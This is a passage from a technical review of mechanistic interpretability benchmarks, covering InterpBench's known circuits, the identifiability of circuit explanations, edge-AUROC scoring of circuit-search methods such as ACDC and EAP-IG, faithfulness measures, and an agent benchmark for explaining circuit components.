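| Circuit head for u | yes | u | circuit | right |
| Circuit head for v | yes | v | circuit | right |
| One unused head | no | | circuit | right |
| Both unused heads | yes | u and v | unused heads | wrong |

This model would score 100% on every single swap, although its unused heads can override the circuit. The example is invented, and gradient descent may never produce a model like it. But ordinary training does produce backup behaviour, such as that of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

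The 50% sampling that Anders and Garriga-Alonso introduced exposes this scheme because it swaps any given pair together a quarter of the time. Larger groups are harder to detect. If any one of eight unused components can stand in for the other seven, the fault appears only when training swaps all eight, which happens once in 256 draws on average. The procedure also never swaps circuit components and unused ones in the same run.

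Gupta and colleagues trained their 69 later models with random subsets, but they list only ordinary accuracy and the two swap accuracies for those models. Repeating the joint mean ablation on them would take little compute and would show whether the change helped.

### Can two algorithms both be right?

Méloux and colleagues argue that even if a model passes every test perfectly, the tests may not single out one explanation. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. An explanation of a network would be identifiable if it were the only one that could pass the tests researchers use.

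They checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, using the two strategies researchers usually follow. One is to find a circuit that does the task and then interpret its parts. In their XOR network, 85 circuits did the task perfectly, and these had 45,543 interpretations in total. The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms. Both reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways in total to place them in the network.

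These counts are somewhat inflated. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, one valid explanation computes

(A or B) and not (A and B)

while a second computes

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The two explanations are equivalent by De Morgan's laws. They also use the same two neurons, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed in the second, so most people would call them one explanation. But the network does have a real ambiguity, because another of its neurons could equally well carry "A or B".

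The problem grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

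### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched the language model GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits, penalising the reuse of edges from earlier results. They found two circuits that each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues distinguish such alternative circuits from backup behaviour, in which a component takes over only after another has failed. They also criticise benchmarks such as InterpBench for assuming that each task has one correct circuit.

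It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When the experimenters removed the first circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit is therefore not an independent backup. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model is switched off.

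Yavuz tested every subset of a 12-neuron group instead of searching for whole circuits. The questions had two steps, such as naming the villain of the film whose hero is Simba. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the question about the hero made three small language models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 model-question pairs where this kind of switch worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause it. Finding two such subsets was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. The subsets can change an answer, which is a weaker property than being able to produce one.

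Researchers also disagree about whether such alternatives are different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues consider many of them versions of one mechanism, because circuits with different edges did equally well on each other's inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

SIIT avoids part of this problem because it chooses in advance which component carries each variable, and its strictness loss provides a causal reason for leaving the other components out. Méloux and colleagues recommend this kind of requirement for anyone who wants a unique explanation. However, SIIT optimises the measure on which both XOR algorithms scored 100%, so a model could match both the intended program and a rival program on every swap. Sun and Toneva therefore treat such a match as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model implements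 an algorithm. Benchmark builders could write a few plausible rival programs for each task, run the same swaps against them, and publish the ones that also pass.

### Do several tasks narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues expected networks that compute more gates to have fewer alternative explanations. The number of valid explanations per gate did fall as the number of gates rose to four, but they found no significant further change with five or six.

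This is encouraging for models with several known circuits. If the tasks compete for neurons, each circuit may have fewer rivals, so the known answer may be closer to the only answer. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over to the merged transformers:

- Each logic-gate network computes all its gates on every input and reports every result. A merged transformer reports the result of one task at a time.
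- The logic-gate networks stayed the same size as tasks were added. A merged transformer takes the largest dimensions that any of its tasks needs and has spare heads, so it may not be short of neurons at all.
- Widening a network increased the number of explanations enormously, and even a small transformer is much wider than three neurons.
- The circuit counts include only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. If training on more gates spreads each computation over more neurons, some valid circuits may have become too large to count.

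Experimenters could repeat the experiment on merged transformers by training the same task alone and alongside one, two or three others in a transformer of fixed size. Nobody could list every explanation of such a model, but they could compare how many of a fixed set of rival programs pass in each case.

### When a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the expected features

Anders and Garriga-Alonso noticed that if an SAE did not find an expected variable in their merged models, the result would be ambiguous. If an SAE trained on the shared MLP has no feature for "below", the variable for a running total below zero, the SAE may have missed it, or the SAE may have described the MLP correctly and SIIT may not have put the variable there in the expected form. They called this "a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem" and did not resolve it. The compressed-computation model raised the same difficulty,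 because the answer against which methods would be tested turned out to be doubtful.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72% to 81% of the errors that three circuit-search methods made on InterpBench were missed edges of the known circuit. Some of those edges may matter little to the trained model. For example, the known circuit of InterpBench's copying model includes a component that has no effect.

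For an SAE, the known variable makes it possible to separate the two explanations. The experimenter can compute "below" for every string and look for it directly:

1. Train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the MLP's outputs, to predict the variable, and test it on new strings. Include strings that differ in "below" but match in related quantities such as the latest bracket, so that the probe cannot rely on those instead.
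2. Use distributed alignment search to fit a direction along which swaps change the model's answers as the program predicts. The same swap should leave the other task's variable alone.
3. Compare the fitted direction with the SAE's features. Then pass the MLP's output through the SAE and repeat the swap, to see whether the SAE has preserved the direction.
4. Make artificial activations by adding up the fitted directions, each multiplied by its variable's true value, and train the same kind of SAE on them. If it cannot recover directions that the experimenter put in, the fault lies with the SAE or with how often the variables occur together.

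A probe alone is not enough, because information can be present without being used. The combination is more informative:

| Probe | Swap along the fitted direction | SAE feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | missing | The training, or a non-linear code |
| works | fails | missing | The variable is present, but the model uses it in another form |
| works | works | missing | The SAE |
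| works | works | split into several | The SAE found the variable but divided it more finely than the program does |

A model can encode a variable non-linearly even if its swap accuracies are perfect. Suppose that "below" is true when exactly one of two outputs of an MLP is on. A later MLP can compute this, so swapping the whole output has the right effect. But no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, and there is no single direction for an SAE to find. It would therefore be wrong to expect one feature per variable, even though the component's label is correct.

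Looking for such codes with a more flexible map than a single direction is risky. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task in randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. The maps themselves had learned the computation that the experimenters were looking for in the models.

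Experimenters should therefore start with linear directions and run the same procedure on an untrained transformer of the same size. An untrained MLP can preserve much of the information in a short string, so a probe may do well on it too. If the probe does no better on the trained model, its success isn't evidence about the effect of SIIT. If only a non-linear map works, experimenters should consider its complexity as well as its score, because Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough later in the language models' training.

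## How do interpretability methods score on known circuits?

Most published scores on known circuits are for circuit-search methods, which rank a model's edges by how much they seem to matter for a task. The builders fixed the circuit in advance, so researchers can compare the ranking with it. The best methods now score well on the standard metric, edge AUROC, but it can be high even when most of the top-ranked edges are wrong.

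### Edge AUROC

Edge AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge of the known circuit above a random edge outside it. Suppose a model has eight edges, three of them in the circuit, and a method ranks them like this:

| Rank | In the known circuit? | Outside edges ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 5 |
| 3 | no | |
| 4 | yes | 4 |
| 5–8 | no | |

There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pair a circuit edge with an outside edge. The method puts 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 of these pairs in the right order (a tie would count as half), so its AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93.

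The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of circuit edges kept against the share of non-circuit edges kept as the cut-off moves down the ranking. The area under it equals the probability above. This score doesn't require choosing a cut-off, which is useful because methods differ in how many edges they return.

AUROC penalizes wrong edges at the top of the ranking less when the circuit is a small part of the model. Suppose a model has 106 edges, six of them in the circuit. If a method ranks five outside edges first, then the six circuit edges, then everything else, its AUROC is 95/100 = 0.95, but only one of its top six edges is in the circuit.

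### The methods

ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along one edge at a time with a signal from another input, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that sets how much of each component to keep, with a penalty for keeping too much. An edge-level version learns a mask value for every edge.

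Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids separate interventions by estimating every edge's effect from gradients:

score(e) = (m_corrupted − m_clean) · g

Here m_clean is the signal along edge e on the original input, m_corrupted is the signal on an altered input, and g is the gradient of the task's loss with respect to m_clean. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

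Averaging gradients helps when the loss is flat near the original input. Suppose the altered input moves a signal from 0 to 1. The loss stays at 0 until the signal reaches 0.4, rises linearly to 1 as the signal reaches 0.6, then stays at 1. The gradient at the start is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0, although the full change raises the loss by 1. If EAP-IG takes the gradient at ten evenly spaced points (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), two of them fall on the slope, where the gradient is 5. The average is 2 × 5/10 = 1, which matches the actual increase in loss.

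### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran these five methods on their 16 main InterpBench models. The middle column below gives the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen model exceeds the other method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model:

| ACDC against | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, node level | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge level | 0.54 | 0.028 |
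| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain EAP, but it did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. The result against edge-level probing looks odd because 0.54 is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, yet the p-value is below 0.05. Gupta and colleagues name a test for independent samples, which would give a far higher p-value here. Their figures look more like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. The smallest p-value they report, 0.000031, is 2/2¹⁶, the lowest a paired signed-rank test on 16 models can produce. ACDC therefore probably beat edge-level probing on most models, but only by a little.

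ACDC and subnetwork probing had scored about equally in earlier evaluations, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand. Their scores differed on known circuits, though part of the gap comes from the output format. Node-level subnetwork probing returns components rather than edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever the method kept both components it connects. When two components are in the circuit but the edge between them is not, the method gets an unavoidable false positive.

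Plain EAP may have done badly because SIIT models have very small gradients, as in the flat stretch of the example. ACDC doesn't use gradients, and the small gradients did not seem to affect EAP-IG. But ACDC did worse than every method except EAP on a model that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, and nobody has explained why.

### How many circuits does InterpBench contain?

The 86 models now in InterpBench contain far fewer distinct circuits. Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2026 when they wanted to train a search method on some known circuits and test it on others. Such a test means little if the same circuit appears on both sides, so they looked for repeats. They left out two indirect-object models and sorted the other 84 as follows:

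| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Same circuit as one of 8 models they kept | 48 |
| Defective as released | 1 |
| Too closely related to a test model | 2 |
| Kept for training | 18 |
| Kept for testing | 15 |

Two models count as repeats here if their known circuits have the same edges, even if they compute different functions. Many of the later InterpBench tasks apply one fixed function, such as square, cube or sine, to each number in a list. A single MLP can compute any of these functions with a lookup table, which probably explains most of the repetition. An average over all 84 models would count a few simple circuits many times, and a method that learns from examples could match a new model to a circuit from its training examples.

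Tan and colleagues also checked whether any programs had the same template, the same structure or provably the same behaviour, and whether any circuit was a relabelled copy of another. By these standards, their final 25 training models formed only seven unrelated groups. The 16 test models were all unrelated to each other and to the training set.

The totals of 25 and 16 include eight successful models from the researchers' attempt to train transformers on 30 more TracrBench programs. One of the programs did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues had tried different loss weights and longer training for their own additions, so more tuning might have fixed some of the failures. Still, about 70% of these single-task attempts failed, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to train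 one model on several tasks.

### A network that learns to find circuits

Circuit searches normally start afresh on each model. Tan and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network on the 25 training models, using the known circuits as labels. For every edge, the network receives:

- the activations of the component that sends the signal, on the original and the altered input;
- the signal along the edge in both cases;
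- the gradient at the receiving component, and the same gradient carried back to the sender.

The network passes information between connected parts of the model before it scores each edge, so an edge's score can depend on its neighbours. This makes sense because edges interact. For example, changing only one of two signals that enter the same MLP may have no effect, while changing both may have a large effect.

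Cross-validation picked one of 46 versions of the network. On the 16 test models, its median AUROC was 0.946, with the middle half of the models between 0.841 and 0.980. Without the exchange of information between neighbours, the median was 0.926. The network was also tested on larger models than it had trained on, with up to 1,520 edges compared with at most 262 in training.

These figures come from circuits of ten fixed sizes, a procedure that Tan and colleagues took from the 2025 benchmark MIB. The smallest sizes are of little use on small models, since half a percent of 110 edges is less than one edge. EAP-IG had the highest median under this procedure. The order changed again when the researchers used every distinct score as a cut-off, where the method allowed it:

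| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge level | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Subnetwork probing, node level | 0.848 | 0.819 |

The researchers adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph networks, to transformers. For each model, it trains a small network, without using known circuits, to pick edges that preserve the output. With the ten fixed sizes, its median was 0.950, slightly above the graph network's.

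Plain EAP's result is the most surprising, given how badly it did in 2024. Its mean is well below its median, so it seems to work on most models and fail on a few. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten InterpBench tasks. EAP's circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's answers on average on eight of the tasks, but only 59% and 26% on the other two. EAP-IG's circuits reached at least 99.7% on all ten. The choice of models may explain the change since 2024. Many later models reached slightly less than 100% on the swap accuracies, so their gradients may be larger than those of the 16 original models, though nobody seems to have tested this.

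Tan and colleagues also limited each method to at most the number of edges in the known circuit, which is 5.7% of all edges in the median test model. Around half of the edges the graph network returned under this limit were wrong, despite its high AUROC. Its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall was 0.46. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG did better on both measures. Without the exchange between neighbours, the network's precision fell to 0.38 and its recall to 0.30, much larger drops than in its AUROC.

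A network trained on benchmark circuits may also learn regularities of the benchmark, such as that MLPs usually belong to the circuit. A useful control would rank edges by how often they occur in the training circuits, without using the model being analyzed.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

MIB mostly tests methods on language models whose circuits are unknown, so its main scores combine a circuit's faithfulness at the ten sizes. Both kinds of subnetwork probing beat the graph network on these scores, but neither was better at finding the known edges. Evidently, a method can be better at preserving a model's output without being better at recovering its circuit.

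Faithfulness can also fail to pick the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour, as Geng and colleagues found when they compared known circuits with edited rivals of the same size. They gave each circuit S two scores:

- F(S) is faithfulness, measured as minus the average KL divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit. The experimenters computed it with resample, mean or zero ablation.
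- Q(S) is the share of fresh prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, always with resample ablation.

Faithfulness misranks a pair if one circuit has the higher F and the other has the higher Q. To make the rivals, the experimenters replaced one edge of a known circuit, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of its edges, up to 30 times at each level. Pooling the roughly 156,000 pairs of rivals from the ten InterpBench tasks gives these rates:

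| Ablation used for F | Pairs misranked | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more | Median loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 3% | 0.7% | 0.5 points |
| Mean | 6% | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Zero | 33% | 23% | 13.7 points |

Resampling ranked a rival and the known circuit in the wrong order in 0% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the task, and the average loss was at most 0.34 points. With zero ablation, the error rate ranged from 0% to 77%.

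The 3x + 2 example shows how zero ablation can go wrong. Suppose node A supplies 3x and is the whole known circuit, while node B always supplies the 2. The inputs are −½, 0 and ½, so the right outputs are ½, 2 and 3½. If zero ablation removes B, the known circuit's outputs are all too low by 2, and its mean squared error is 4. If it removes A instead, B alone always outputs 2, and the mean squared error is 1.5. B therefore scores better than the known circuit, even though its output doesn't depend on the input. Resampling B leaves its constant in place, so the known circuit makes no errors.

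Resampling can also disturb a circuit because its parts receive signals from a different prompt, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. They tested this idea on 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half from InterpBench, whose wrong order persisted on fresh prompts. In each pair, they restored some of the full model's original signals to the ablated part and checked whether faithfulness now favoured the better circuit. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair, and in 96 pairs at least one selection corrected the order on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

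This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. But a search with fifty attempts could easily succeed by chance, so the result would be more convincing if it were compared with how often the same search reverses correct rankings. Restored signals can also give a circuit information that it would never have computed by itself.

The errors are not confined to artificial rivals. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that the same method had found. These are the misranking rates on InterpBench:

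| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7% | 11% | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| ACDC | 8% | 26% | 52% |
| Subnetwork probing, edge level | 16% | 15% | 39% |

With resampling, the average loss was at most 0.34 points for any method, so most of these mistakes were between circuits that are almost equally good. On four tasks in naturally trained language models, mistakes with resampling were more common, at rates of 13% to 24%, and the losses averaged 0.9 to 2 points. Someone who uses resampling scores to choose between two runs of one method will usually lose little, but zero ablation is a much worse guide.

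Even Q is a poor measure of whether a method has found the known circuit. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers slightly more often than the known circuit did, and they tied on the tenth. But the methods were allowed many edges. To run a known circuit edge by edge, the experimenters kept every outgoing connection of each of its components, which expanded one circuit from 30 listed edges to 587. A method that can return 587 edges can reproduce the model's answers without distinguishing the 30 listed edges from the rest.

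### Can agents explain the circuits?

Edge scores measure whether a method found the right parts of a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduced AgenticInterpBench in June 2026 to test whether a language-model agent can explain what each part does. The benchmark covers 84 InterpBench models with 163 circuit components, 120 of them MLPs. The agent gets the known circuit and a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs. It has to choose one of five role labels for each component, describe the component's job in words, and say what the task is. In the model that counts x's, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" that marks each x, and the attention head is an "aggregator" that averages the marks.

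The agent, HyVE, studies one component at a time. It inspects the activations, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, with up to three attempts in total. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. On a sample of ten tasks, these grades agreed well with human grades.

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
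|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Testing was the weak point in this experiment. The three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they often planned tests that checked only part of the hypothesis or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests but had the most trouble running them. Much stronger models have come out since this experiment, so current agents would probably do better, especially at writing code that runs.

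The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose "mapper", the label for a component that converts one value into another, would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. This benchmark also contains the repeated circuits that Tan and colleagues found. They matter less for the written descriptions, since two models with the same one-MLP circuit may compute different functions, such as a square and a cube, and the agent has to identify which function each model computes.

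An agent can also guess the task from the examples without looking inside the model. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly described 77% of the 31 tasks it was given, the same share as HyVE with the same language model. It ran an intervention on only 15 of these tasks, and on four it never loaded the transformer. An agent that saw only the examples would be a good baseline for the task score.

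The experimenters also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, that adds three numbers. Human judges rated the descriptions of its ten components:

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best component descriptions on the known circuits but by far the worst on the Llama circuit. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the right answer for a cause of it. The Llama circuit includes components that look important but have little effect when an experimenter changes them. In AgenticInterpBench, the agent receives only components that belong to the known circuit, so a model that confuses correlation with cause probably loses fewer points. Ten components are a small sample, but adding a few decoys from outside the circuit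 would be an easy way to improve the benchmark.

### How should a benchmark score overlapping circuits?

All of these scores come from models with one known circuit each. There seems to be no published score for any method, including sparse autoencoders, on a transformer with several overlapping known circuits. The closest results are on toy models for parameter decomposition and on mixtures of tasks in language models, where nobody knows the true circuits.

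If a benchmark only computed edge AUROC for each task, a method that merged the circuits would lose very little score. Suppose a model has 110 edges, and tasks A and B each use two of them, with no edge in common. A method gives all four edges the same top score on both tasks. For task A, each circuit edge ranks above 106 outside edges and ties with B's two, so the AUROC is (106 + 1)/108 = 0.99, and it is the same for B.

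A second AUROC would expose the problem by comparing A's edges only with those that belong to B and not to A, and reporting how often A's edges rank higher. The merged answer would score 0.5, while a method that separates the circuits would score 1. The benchmark should also give precision and recall for each task at the size of the known circuit, because the graph network's results show how much AUROC can hide.

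The shared component needs a separate score because it belongs in the circuits for both tasks, and a method should get credit for including it in each. In the models that Anders and Garriga-Alonso built, however, the tasks share only MLPs, and some methods rank MLPs highly whatever the task, as EAP-IG did in the Gemma model that Li and Subramani studied. Such a method would find every shared component without detecting that it is shared. To catch this, a benchmark could include merged models in which some MLPs serve only one task, and report how often a method wrongly assigns those MLPs to both.

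Methods that look inside components, such as SAEs, need a score for each task's variable. Recall the MLP whose two neurons mix "below" (b) and "repeat" (r), with n₁ = b + r and n₂ = b − r + 1. Both variables are 0 on the base input, and only b is 1 on the source input. The experimenter wants to transfer b alone:

| What the experimenter swaps | Neurons afterwards | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
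| The direction (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 only | 1 and 1 | ½ | ½ |

An SAE feature along (1, 1) changes b completely and does not change r. A feature that matches neuron 1 moves both halfway, but its activity goes up whenever b does, so a score based on correlation might still accept it as a detector of b. For each variable, the benchmark should therefore report how much of the intended change the best-matching feature produces and how much it changes the other task's variable. It should choose that feature on one set of strings and score it on another, because with thousands of features, one may fit by chance.

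These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside scores from models that do each task alone. If a method finds the bracket balancer's circuit in a single-task model but not in a merged model of the same size, the extra task is the likely cause. Training each model with several seeds would help rule out an unlucky run. Four tasks allow eleven merged models, but these are not independent cases, because each of the four programs would appear in seven of them. A method that fails on one program could fail in all seven for the same reason.
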